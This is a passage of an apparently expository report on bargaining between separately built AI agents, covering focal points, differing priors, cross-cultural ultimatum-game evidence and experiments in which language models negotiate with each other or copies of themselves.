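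Experiments with people give mixed support for selecting equilibria in this way. Harrison, in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, calls the experimental support strong and cites two studies. But *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment with two strategies in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and only half of the participants chose the corresponding strategy. A criterion that only half of players follow, even when payoff dominance and risk dominance agree, is a weak basis for predicting what a stranger's agent will claim.

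### Focal points and shared coin tosses

People often coordinate without this theory, by choosing what stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

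In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested whether labels that stand out help people coordinate when their interests conflict. When both players earned the same whichever option they coordinated on, such a label helped them coordinate often. When each player earned even slightly more from a different option, the labels lost much of their effect and many pairs failed to match. This is a problem for bargaining, where the parties by definition prefer different outcomes.

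Bargainers sometimes share a focal point, usually an even split. In Gächter and Riedl's experiment, the quiz winners' and losers' old claims may have acted as a competing focal point.

For the machine hours, what stands out depends on how the problem is described. An agent that looks at hours will notice the split of 60 hours each, and one that looks at points will notice the split of 80 points each. B's limit of 80 hours might stand out to either agent. Stastny and colleagues note more generally that symmetric games have natural focal points, while asymmetric games may not. Agents that learned from similar data, such as language models trained on much the same text, might notice the same things, but this needs to be tested in experiments.

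In symmetric problems, such as the concert game with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the agents can also use the shared coin toss. It needs no enforcement, because if the coin lands on Bach, the player who prefers Stravinsky gets 2 points by going along and 0 by refusing. Game theorists call an arrangement like this, in which the players condition their choices on a signal, a correlated equilibrium. The signal has to be shared, because if the players randomise separately, there is an equilibrium in which they end up at the same concert only 48% of the time and average 1.2 points each instead of 2.5.

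Both players must be able to see the coin and trust that it is fair. Two software agents could simulate a coin flip by committing to secret numbers, then revealing them and checking whether the sum is odd or even. Agents that expect to meet many times can take turns instead.

A coin is much less useful when the problem is asymmetric, because agents with different rules disagree about the odds. They could use even odds between their two proposals. For the machine hours, an even chance of 72 hours for A and 48 for B or 40 for A and 80 for B is worth 112 points to A and 64 to B, which is much better for both than nothing. But that is a new bargaining rule, and a poor one if developers can anticipate it, because an agent gets more from it when its own principle gives it a larger share. If A's developer had given it the utilitarian rule, A would have an even chance of 120 hours or 40, and its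 expected payoff would rise from 112 points to 160.

### When agents start from different beliefs

So far, A and B have known each other's payoffs and options. When they don't, the standard solution in game theory is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player does its best given its beliefs about the other's private information. It assumes a common prior, meaning that the players start from the same probabilities and know that they do. Clifton uses the term "prior selection problem" for the question of where those probabilities should come from.

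Suppose B announces that it has irrevocably bound itself to claiming 80 hours. Some agents can bind themselves like this and others can only bluff, and A can't tell which kind B is. If A believes the announcement, it should claim 40 hours and take 80 points. If A thinks B is bluffing and will settle for 48 hours when pressed, it should claim 72 hours. Claiming 72 is better for A if it puts the chance that B is bound below about 44%.

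If B really can bind itself, it will do so when it thinks A will give way. Suppose B believes A puts the chance that B's claim is true at 60%, but A actually puts it at 30%. B binds itself, A resists because it thinks B is bluffing, and both get nothing. With a common prior, B would have known whether A's estimate was above 44%, the point at which A gives way, and would not have bound itself if A was going to resist. Clifton analyzes the same structure with a threat in place of a claim, and shows that the threat can be carried out only if the two sides' beliefs differ.

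Agents built by different companies are likely to start with different beliefs. Torges mentions that a neural network's random initial weights and the opponents it trains against could shape an agent's beliefs about others. Several sets of starting beliefs can be equally reasonable, and no rule of individual rationality selects one. Stastny and colleagues therefore treat disagreement over beliefs, like disagreement over what is fair, as a possible source of normative disagreement.

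Experience sometimes can't correct a bad starting belief. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, a 2021 working paper by Clifton, shows this with an ultimatum game over a pot of size 1, in which the responder rejects offers below 0.2. One explanation is that the responder mostly dislikes unfairness, and would still reject anything below 0.15 if the game were certain never to be repeated. Another is that the responder mostly wants a reputation for toughness, and would then accept anything above 0.05. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every game the proposer has watched, so no amount of watching changes how likely the proposer thinks each one is.

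The proposer then plays a single game that both sides know will not be repeated, and the first explanation is the true one. A proposer who started out thinking the explanations equally likely offers slightly more than 0.15, which the responder accepts. A proposer who started out 90% sure of the reputation explanation offers slightly more than 0.05, which the responder rejects, so both get nothing. Clifton admits to choosing a prior that would produce a bad result, and the example does need a lopsided one. The low offer leaves the proposer about 0.95 of the pot if the responder accepts it, while the higher offer guarantees about 0.85, so the low offer is worth making only if the proposer is more than about 89% sure of the reputation explanation. If rejection were worse for the proposer than losing the pot, the proposer would need to be much more confident to justify the low offer.

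Different starting beliefs don't always make behaviour harder to predict. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, drops the common prior from a standard global game and finds a single equilibrium when the players' disagreement is public and substantial. When the disagreement is small, there may be one equilibrium or several, depending on how precise the players' private information is compared with their priors. But a single equilibrium in his model depends on the disagreement being public, and an agent may not know what the other believes. In the case of B's announcement, B's mistake about A's belief caused the damage.

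Clifton objects that settling the disagreement by averaging the agents' reported probabilities would reward lying, since an agent facing a threat would do well to understate how seriously it takes the threat. He suggests that developers could instead agree in advance on a standard for how well a belief fits the evidence both agents have seen, and have the agents adopt the belief that scores best. This would remove the disagreement when the shared evidence favours one belief. When two beliefs fit that evidence equally well, as in the ultimatum example, the developers would also have to agree on which one to use.

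## Fairness norms across human societies

People who grew up with different customs for sharing sometimes have to bargain with each other. Torges compares them to separately developed AI systems, with upbringing in place of training. Economists and anthropologists have measured how much ideas of a fair split vary between societies, and a few have observed people from different societies bargaining with each other.

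### What the ultimatum and dictator games measure

Most of this evidence comes from two games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The dictator game is the same except that the responder can't refuse. The players usually don't know who their partner is.

If both players in an ultimatum game wanted only money and knew this about each other, the responder would accept any positive amount and the proposer would offer the smallest amount possible. Students rarely play this way. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that students most often offer half, offer between 40% and 45% on average, and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, students most often give nothing, and the average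 gift is between 20% and 30%.

An offer in the ultimatum game can reflect both generosity and fear of refusal. Suppose a proposer is sure that the responder will accept 40%, and thinks there is a two in three chance that the responder will accept 10%. Either offer would leave the proposer with 60% on average, so a selfish proposer who dislikes risk would offer 40%. The dictator game removes this risk because the recipient cannot refuse. Orma herders in Kenya offered 44% on average in the ultimatum game and gave 31% in the dictator game, which suggests that generosity accounted for roughly 70% of their ultimatum offers. For the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, who offered 37% and gave 32%, the figure is 86%. These shares are rough, because people may think that different customs apply in the dictator game.

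A refusal costs the responder money, so it shows that the responder cares about something besides money, often a norm they will pay to enforce. But it shows only the least that a person will accept, which can be far below what that person considers fair. If students refuse offers of 20% about half the time, the typical student's minimum is about 20%. If that student considers an equal split fair, each unit of shortfall from it hurts about two thirds as much as a unit is worth. If agents A and B felt equally strongly, A would settle for about 29 machine hours and B for 32, though they consider 72 and 80 hours fair.

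### Fifteen small-scale societies

Before the late 1990s, nearly all players in these experiments were university students, and students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta played the ultimatum game in much the same way. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich then ran it with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, and their offers were far lower. To test whether this result was unusual, Henrich and colleagues had field researchers run the game in 15 societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. In total, 564 pairs each played one anonymous game with at least a day's wages at stake. The table gives the results for ten of the societies.

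| Society | Average offer | Refusals | Stake in days' wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | – | 10 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 1 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 | 1 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1.4 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 1.4 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 1.2 |
| Kazakhs, Mongolia | 36% | 0 of 10 | 8 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 3 |
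| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 2.3 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 | 1 |

The table omits refusals for Lamalera because the researcher there showed responders invented offers. Proposers did not commonly offer the minimum in any of the 15 societies.

Refusals varied at least as much as offers. About half of the offers to Quichua and Tsimane responders were 30% or lower, and the responders accepted all of these low offers. The Hadza, who are foragers, refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or lower. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. Henrich and colleagues connect this with the gift-giving customs of Melanesia, where accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, and the giver may later demand repayment at an inconvenient time or as political support. So a refusal doesn't always mean that the offer was too small.

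Other results also resemble local customs. When whale hunters in Lamalera bring in a large catch, a designated person carefully divides it among the crew, the sailmaker and other members of the community. Most Lamalera proposers offered half, and most of the rest offered more. Successful Aché hunters give up their own share of the meat, and Aché proposers mostly offered 40% or half. The Hadza share meat too, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players brought habits like these into the experiment.

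Fear of refusal doesn't easily explain the high offers. For each society where responders had refused some offers, and had refused low ones more often than high ones, the researchers estimated which offer would have earned the proposer the most money. The average offer was higher than this estimate in all of these societies, though in about half of them the gap was small enough to be chance. Dislike of risk could in principle explain the gap, but when the researchers measured attitudes to risk among Mapuche farmers in Chile and Sangu herders and farmers in Tanzania, both groups tended to like gambles, and their attitudes didn't predict their offers.

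Pessimism about rejection fits the offers in six societies, where the average offer was just above what a proposer would choose under the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with the data. These proposers behaved as if the highest offer that anyone might refuse was certain to be refused. If that is why they offered so much, their offers partly reflect what they think their neighbours will accept.

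Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on two features that might predict their average offers. The first is how much people depend on cooperating with others outside their close family. The second is market integration, which combines how often people trade in markets, how large their settlements are and how much decision-making takes place above the household. Together, the two rankings accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. The fitted equation predicts an average offer of about 34% for the Machiguenga, who rank low on both, and about 52% for Lamalera, which ranks high on both. The actual averages were 26% and 57%.

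This evidence is weaker than it may sound. The researchers made most of the rankings by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order, and they acknowledge that the result is subjective. They also can't tell whether markets make people offer more or whether people who share readily are quicker to develop markets. Within societies, individuals who did more wage labour generally didn't offer more. Among the Tsimane, offers varied between villages, but not with distance from the nearest market town.

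### How much of the variation comes from culture

Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40% of the sum being divided, and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders' behavior differed across regions of the world, but proposers' behavior did not. With one exception, standard measures of national culture couldn't explain the differences between responders.

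The contrast with the small-scale societies, where offers varied a great deal, probably has to do with who played. University students in industrialised countries may have more in common with each other than with Amazonian farmers. Henrich and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, adults outside universities in industrialised countries behaved much like students.

In *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, Marini and Ulivieri (2024) combined cross-country results from several kinds of experiment, including dictator games. They found that a country's level of individualism predicted the results even after they controlled for economic development and cultural diversity within the country.

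Refusing 20% of a small sum costs little, so people might stop refusing low offers when more money is involved. The evidence is somewhat mixed. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offer a smaller share of larger sums and that responders refuse less often. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which a 25-fold increase in the stake changed offers by only 1 to 2 percentage points, and others in which proposers offered slightly more when the stakes were high. They also report that some Americans still refused 20% of $400. Higher stakes do seem to reduce refusals, but differences in stakes can't account for most of the differences between the small-scale societies. The Aché and Quichua accepted every offer when playing for a single day's wages, and the highest offers came from Lamalera, where the stake was ten days' wages.

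Strange results may mean that players misunderstood the game. In most societies the researchers tested players beforehand and excluded those who had trouble. They scored Mapuche players on their grasp of the game's strategy and their arithmetic, and neither score predicted behaviour. Hadza women who understood the game more quickly made higher offers, but they may have come from larger camps, where women offered more anyway.

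The instructions also differed between sites. For the Aché, the researcher compared the game to dividing the fat of a hunted animal, which may have encouraged them to share. But differences in method can't explain all the variation, because Henrich used identical instructions with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche and students in Los Angeles, and got average offers of 26%, 34% and 48%. He and his colleagues accept that differences between the experimenters may have caused some of it.

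**Variation within societies.** The societies' average offers differ a lot, but only about 12% of the variation in individual offers was between groups. The rest was between people in the same group. Average offers can also differ between groups within a society. The average offer was 40% in the largest Hadza camp and 27% in the smaller camps, even though people often move between camps.

*An Economic Anatomy of Culture* (Chuah, Hoffmann et al., 2005) found a similarly weak link between culture and individual behaviour. The researchers had 366 British and Malaysian Chinese participants play the ultimatum game and then answer more than 200 questions about their values. The two nationalities differed on 11 of the 19 attitudes identified, from religion to women's rights. Yet the attitudes that best predicted offers accounted for only about 12% of the variation in offers. A negotiator who knows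 a stranger's nationality, or even their opinions, therefore still knows little about what they will offer.

### When people from different cultures bargain with each other

Bargaining may fail more often between people from societies with different norms. Torges cites a 2011 review by Matsumoto and Hwang, in which most studies found less cooperation and more competition between cultures than within them, though a few found no difference. He considers this weak evidence for incompatible norms, because the studies don't seem to control carefully for distrust of strangers. Players who distrust foreigners may offer them less and refuse their offers more often, even if everyone has the same idea of a fair split.

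Experimenters could separate distrust of foreigners from a difference in norms by hiding where each player's partner comes from. Players can't distrust a partner for being foreign if they don't know it, but their norms would still clash. Experimenters could also compare failures according to which side makes the offer. Distrust should cause extra failures whichever side proposes, while a difference in norms should cause them only when the usual offers in the proposer's society are lower than responders in the other society will accept.

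Different norms don't necessarily lead to many more failures overall, as the results for the Hadza and the Machiguenga illustrate. Hadza responders refused 43% of offers of 20% or less, and about 12% of higher ones. If they responded the same way to the offers Machiguenga proposers usually make, they would refuse about 27%, slightly more than the 24% they refuse among themselves. Machiguenga responders would refuse about 4% of Hadza offers, compared with 5% of offers from their own group. On average, about 15% of games between the two groups would fail, compared with 14% of games within them.

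In this calculation, the failure rate depends almost entirely on who is responding. Mixing the groups would add many failures only if the societies with the strictest responders also had the most generous proposers, so that each society's offers suited its own responders. Henrich and colleagues found little sign of this in the nine societies they could test. The offer that would have earned the proposer the most didn't help predict actual offers after they controlled for market integration and cooperation. Likewise, if proposers make similar offers everywhere, as Oosterbeek and colleagues found, pairing them with responders from another region would change where deals fail but would barely change how many fail.

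One of the experiments in the small-scale societies mixed two groups, the Achuar and the Quichua, who live together in the village of Conambo in Ecuador and often intermarry. The researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same mix of responders. Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%, but only 2 of the 29 games ended in a refusal. The two groups clearly had different ideas of what to offer, but this led to few refusals because responders from both were willing to accept low offers. The sample is small, though, and the result may not hold for groups that know each other less well.

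Chuah and colleagues paired some Malaysian and British players with a compatriot and others with someone they knew to be of the other nationality. Malaysian proposers offered 46.3% on average and British proposers 44.2%, a small but statistically significant difference. Responders of the two nationalities refused 11.6% and 12.4% of offers, which is not a significant difference. These figures combine games between compatriots with mixed games, so they don't show directly whether the mixed games failed more often. But about 12% of all the games failed, below the 16% average in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, so a large effect of mixing seems unlikely. Chuah, Hoffmann and colleagues (2007), in *Do cultures clash?*, report cultural differences in behaviour both within and between the two nationalities. Such differences could lead to more failed deals, or could only change who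 gets the larger share.

The most interesting study for understanding agents with different payoffs is *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility in Bargaining* (Boarini, Laslier and Robin, 2009), in which French and Indian players made ultimatum offers to each other. When the French proposed, most games ended in unequal splits that gave the French player more money. When the Indians proposed, the most common outcome was a nearly equal split.

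The same amount of money buys more in India than in France, so "equal" could mean equal money or equal purchasing power. Boarini and colleagues explain their results with a norm of equalising the purchasing power of what players earn in the game. They found no sign that players tried to make up for differences in wealth outside the game, which would have meant giving the Indian players more.

Each side's proposers also seem to have preferred the measure that favoured them. Equal purchasing power gives the French player more money, and equal money gives the Indian player more purchasing power. This would fit the evidence that people's ideas of fairness depend on their position. A simpler explanation for the French offers is that French proposers expected Indian players to accept less because the money was worth more to them.

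Disagreement over how to measure equality caused little visible harm in this game, because one player chose the split and the other could only accept it or get nothing. But A and B claim their hours at the same time, so neither can adjust to the other's measure.

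## Whether AI models trained on similar human text share a bargaining norm

Companies train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately but on overlapping collections of human writing. If the models learned the same idea of a fair split from the shared text, agents built on them might agree without any coordination between the companies.

Experiments show that models from different companies lean towards even splits in some games but often make very different offers. Two of the experiments below paired different models and counted failures. In both, bargaining failed no more often between different models than between copies of the same model. This result is weaker evidence for a shared norm than it seems, because many models will accept almost any offer.

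### Reasons to expect a shared norm, and reasons not to

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it towards the behaviour they want, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Both stages could give separately built models similar bargaining norms. Their pretraining text contains many of the same stories and arguments about sharing, and raters at different companies probably like polite, even-handed answers. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) cites a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues that traces fairness in language-model bargaining to pretraining.

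Human text contains many bargaining norms. It describes societies where people typically offer a quarter of the sum being divided and others where they offer more than half. It also includes much game theory, in which a rational proposer offers as little as possible. The norm a model follows may depend on its fine-tuning, which differs between companies, and on the role it plays. It may even depend on the language of the prompt, since writing in different languages describes different customs.

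The people who instruct a model also differ. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, cite a study by Imas and colleagues in which different people wrote prompts for the same model. The differences between those people carried over into the deals and grew larger.

In the machine-hours problem, two agents that both favor equality can still claim more hours between them than are available if one wants equal hours and the other wants equal points.

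Two models may make different offers even if they share a norm, because a low offer may only reflect a belief that the other side will accept it. Models with different norms may still reach agreement, because one side may give way. To show that incompatible norms cause bargaining failures, researchers would have to pair models that follow different norms and find more failures than when each model meets a copy of itself.

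### What models offer and what they would accept

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game with sums from $10 to $10,000. Each model proposed a split in some prompts and named the lowest share it would accept in others. It played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers asked each model every question 50 times.

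| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' behaviour into three modes. In the rational mode, a model offers almost nothing and accepts almost anything. In the human mode, it makes roughly even offers and rejects low ones. In the altruistic mode, it gives away much more than half. When models explained their altruistic offers, they often treated rejection as the main danger. Mistral, for instance, advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 to make acceptance more likely. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning for helpfulness causes this generosity, but they didn't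 test that.

The same model can make very different offers when its role changes. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person. An agent acting for a company would presumably be closer to the advising role, though the prompts in this experiment mentioned no company.

Araujo and Uhlig asked the models separately, so no model received another's offer, but the models' averages allow a rough estimate of which offers they would accept. If each model always made its average offer and refused anything below its average minimum, all six would accept offers from copies of themselves. Offers would fail in 10 of the 30 pairings where the proposer and responder are different models, and GPT-5 mini would be the proposer in five of those.

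This estimate ignores how much the answers change with the sum and the players. According to the researchers' fitted equations for two AIs dividing $10, only 4 of the 30 mixed pairings would fail, all with GPT-5 mini proposing. With larger sums, some models would refuse their own offers. Gemma offered another AI about 5% of $10,000, but as a responder it would have refused anything below about 16%. So a model can apply different standards when it proposes and when it responds, much as people's ideas of fairness depend on their position.

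In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games to separate generous offers from offers made to avoid refusal. They adapted the instructions from an experiment with villagers in northeast India, varied the sum from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and collected 150 answers per model in each condition.

Five models generally offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as people do: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. That is hard to explain by any norm, because the risk of refusal gives a player no reason to offer less. Polachek and his co-authors conclude that these models fail to distinguish the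 two games.

The models again differed widely. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing in the dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. Four of the ten models consistently offered more than the Indian villagers had, two consistently offered less, and the other four offered more or less depending on the sum.

Small changes in the prompt also affected the offers. Nine models offered less when the prompt mentioned that they already had some money, though the effect was very small for three of them. Seven models offered more when asked to decide as a human would. An experiment with a single prompt therefore can't establish which norm a model follows.

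### The pull towards even splits

The best evidence for a shared tendency comes from Liang and Xu, who ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods would be high or low. Both sides knew from their prompts how much value each would lose with every round of delay. In theory, the side that loses less from waiting should get the better deal.

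The more patient side got more of the gain in the models' deals, as theory predicted, but the splits were much closer to even than predicted. When the seller was far more patient, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the gain, but model buyers got 40%. When the buyer was far more patient, the prediction was about 91%, but model buyers got 71%. All nine models showed this pattern. It could reflect a shared norm of equality, but models that gave too little weight to patience would produce the same results.

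The models reached different divisions. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu can't say whether training data, fine-tuning or something else causes these differences.

The pull may also disappear when the parties are very unequal. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents with slightly different valuations still behaved symmetrically, even though one of them had a better option in the short run. When the gap in valuations was large, both suddenly switched to acting in their own interest. A norm that works only between nearly equal parties would help least in problems like the machine hours, where the parties' situations differ and the bargaining solutions give different answers.

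Agents can also split resources equally to avoid the effort of finding a better split. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash play 720 games of four rounds each. In every round, two agents shared a pool of resources, which each needed in different combinations for its own private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before both claimed resources simultaneously. If their combined claims to any resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing for that round.

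Both agents claimed the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. In 48.8% of those rounds, another division would have earned the pair more in total. When one pair, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, could see each other's projects from the start, the share of rounds with such wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7%. Agents committed to equal quantities would have kept to them, so these two seem to have split equally mostly because they didn't know what the other needed.

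The agents also rarely took turns getting the larger reward. The higher earner changed in 16.3% of consecutive pairs of rounds and alternated through all four rounds in 2.2% of the games.

Models from different companies seem to favor some of the same numbers. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro sell an item whose cost to the seller varied from game to game. Both tended to open with round prices, especially 50, rather than calculating a price from the cost. Round numbers could therefore serve as focal points between models, but only help when both sides want to settle on the same one.

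None of these results shows which bargaining solution a model follows. Most of the games involve dividing money or something measured in money. If each player's points are simply its money, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give an even split, so an even offer doesn't distinguish between them. Yao and his co-authors used more complicated scenarios but gave both agents the same best possible reward, which removes much of the asymmetry that makes the rules differ. The machine-hours problem would be a better test because each of the four rules divides the hours differently.

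### Whether pairs of different models fail more often

Liang and Xu also had the strongest model from each company (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max) negotiate with the other two. All 1,440 games in mixed pairs ended in agreement. The strongest models also always reached agreement when they played copies of themselves.

Suppose each model considers the division it reaches with its own copy normal. In games between copies, the buyer's share of the gain was 91% for Qwen3-Max and 38% for GPT-5.2. A Qwen buyer would then expect 91% and a GPT seller 62%, for a total of 153%, similar to the case in which A and B claim 152 hours between them. But the models always reached a deal, and the buyer got about 59%. In the opposite pairing, a GPT buyer would expect 38% and a Qwen seller 9%, which together is less than half of the gain. They shared all of it, and the buyer got about 66%.

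Two copies of a model may not consider the division they agree on fair, since it also depends on how they bargain. But if the models did have different norms, they didn't insist on them, since the differences affected who gained more rather than whether there was a deal. When two models exchanged roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the pair.

Ríos and colleagues found similar differences in a simpler game, in which six models haggled over a price. The seller valued the item at 40 and the buyer at 60. Each model played 20 games in each role against each of the six models, including itself. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and badly as a buyer, GPT-4.1 mini did badly as both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. The other models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

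Different payoffs don't establish that these results are distinct strategic equilibria, as the researchers describe them, because a model can get a better deal simply by opening with a better price. In games between copies of the same model, the opening price strongly predicted the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini (1 would mean the final prices ranked in exactly the same order as the opening prices). Ríos and colleagues don't report how often the different pairs failed to agree.

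The experiment by Yao and his co-authors is closest to the machine-hours problem, because the agents make simultaneous claims and get nothing if the claims add up to more than the supply. Across all scenarios, copies of the same model lost about 19% of rounds this way, and mixed pairs lost 12%. In the most competitive scenarios, every mixed pair lost rounds less often than either model did with its own copy. GPT-5 mini and Claude lost 10.6% of rounds together, while GPT-5 mini lost 22.7% with its copy and Claude lost 30.0%.

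Mixed pairs did not do worse than pairs of the same model, which suggests that clashing norms were not the main cause of failure. The researchers suggest that pairing models with different habits may help when interests conflict. Their analysis of the conversations points to another problem, as agents often agreed on a plan and then claimed something else. A language model that labelled the conversations found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the lost rounds, though its labels matched human annotators' labels only moderately well. Showing GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects reduced lost rounds from 12.3% to 8.1% but hardly affected how often they abandoned agreements.

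Yao and his co-authors also had copies of the same model play the games without talking. In the most competitive scenarios, the copies lost about 78% of rounds, so identical training wasn't enough to produce compatible claims without conversation. This test is harder than the machine-hours problem, though, because neither agent knew what the other's projects required.

AI agents can reach agreement often and still make poor deals. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B. In 160 shopping, taxi, food delivery and apartment rental tasks, buyers and sellers negotiated over price and other terms, such as delivery times or lease length. Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model, but the deals gave up 33% to 43% of the possible joint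 gain on average.

Liu and colleagues also counted how many deals were both nearly efficient and reasonably balanced. A deal counted as balanced if the product of the two sides' gains, each as a fraction of the largest possible joint gain, was at least 0.20. An equal split of the whole gain would give 0.25. At most 8.9% of any model's deals passed both tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the largest joint gain in 21.2% of its deals, but many of these were lopsided. Since each model played both sides, different norms between models can't explain the lost gains.

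### What a habit of accepting hides

Agreement between models is weak evidence of a shared norm if they accept nearly every offer, because an agent that accepts almost any division can make deals with partners that follow any norm. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and programs that calculate the most profitable trade in the same bargaining game. The people made concessions for reasons of fairness, the programs often rejected offers, and the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Agents could achieve similar total gains while behaving very differently.

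Models sometimes accept deals that they should refuse. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest model from each company agreed in 19.2% of cases to a contract that lost money for at least one side, although both sides had instructions to refuse such contracts. The highest rate was 36.2%, for GPT-4o-mini, and the strongest models never did this. So these errors explain some of the weak models' agreements but not those between GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max.

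A more capable model can still give too much away. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-235B negotiated both sides of a car sale with ten terms, from the price to the colour. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither knew. The seller usually identified what the buyer wanted in its reasoning, but often conceded it without demanding anything in return. Opening prices influenced the final deals much more than the agents' preferences did. A user who noticed these concessions would probably want the agent to bargain harder.

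In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues tested models against a rigid strategy called Tough. Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, while OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit. A developer whose agent loses to strategies like Tough has a reason to make it refuse more often. If the developers on both sides do this, neither agent may still be willing to concede, and a difference between their norms that previously affected only who gained more could start to prevent deals.

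Some evidence suggests that training and instructions can move agents away from balanced outcomes. Singh cites work by Lewis and colleagues in which fine-tuning agents to maximise their own reward destroyed the balanced outcomes they had reached before, and work by Chawla and colleagues that recovered nearly balanced outcomes by designing the training differently. He also cites a study that associates aggressive instructions with less fair results. Another agent he describes, by Kwon and colleagues, plans its offers mathematically and responds to concessions with concessions of its own. It earned competitive results for itself but walked away from a noticeable share of negotiations. Ríos and colleagues mention consumer negotiations in which agents deadlocked although a deal would have benefited both. These reports show that agents can fail to agree, but they don't show that different norms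 were the reason.

Telling agents to be patient, a milder form of hard bargaining, had little effect on whether they agreed. When Liang and Xu told both sides that they would lose little by delaying, 98.0% of negotiations between copies of the same model still ended in a deal, compared with 98.9% across all levels of patience. The more patient side got a much larger share, though, so companies have a reason to instruct their agents to be patient. A patient agent can still accept a poor offer in the last round, unlike one ordered to refuse anything below a certain share.

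The machine-hours problem could separate these explanations. Researchers could tell A that 72 hours is fair and B that 80 is, and instruct both to bargain hard without forbidding concessions. They could then compare how often these pairs fail to agree with how often pairs given the same idea of fairness fail under the same bargaining instructions. If the first group failed much more often, that would be direct evidence of breakdown from incompatible norms. Using models from different companies in both groups would show whether their training leads them to agree even when their instructions give them different ideas of fairness.

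## Fairness principles in climate negotiations

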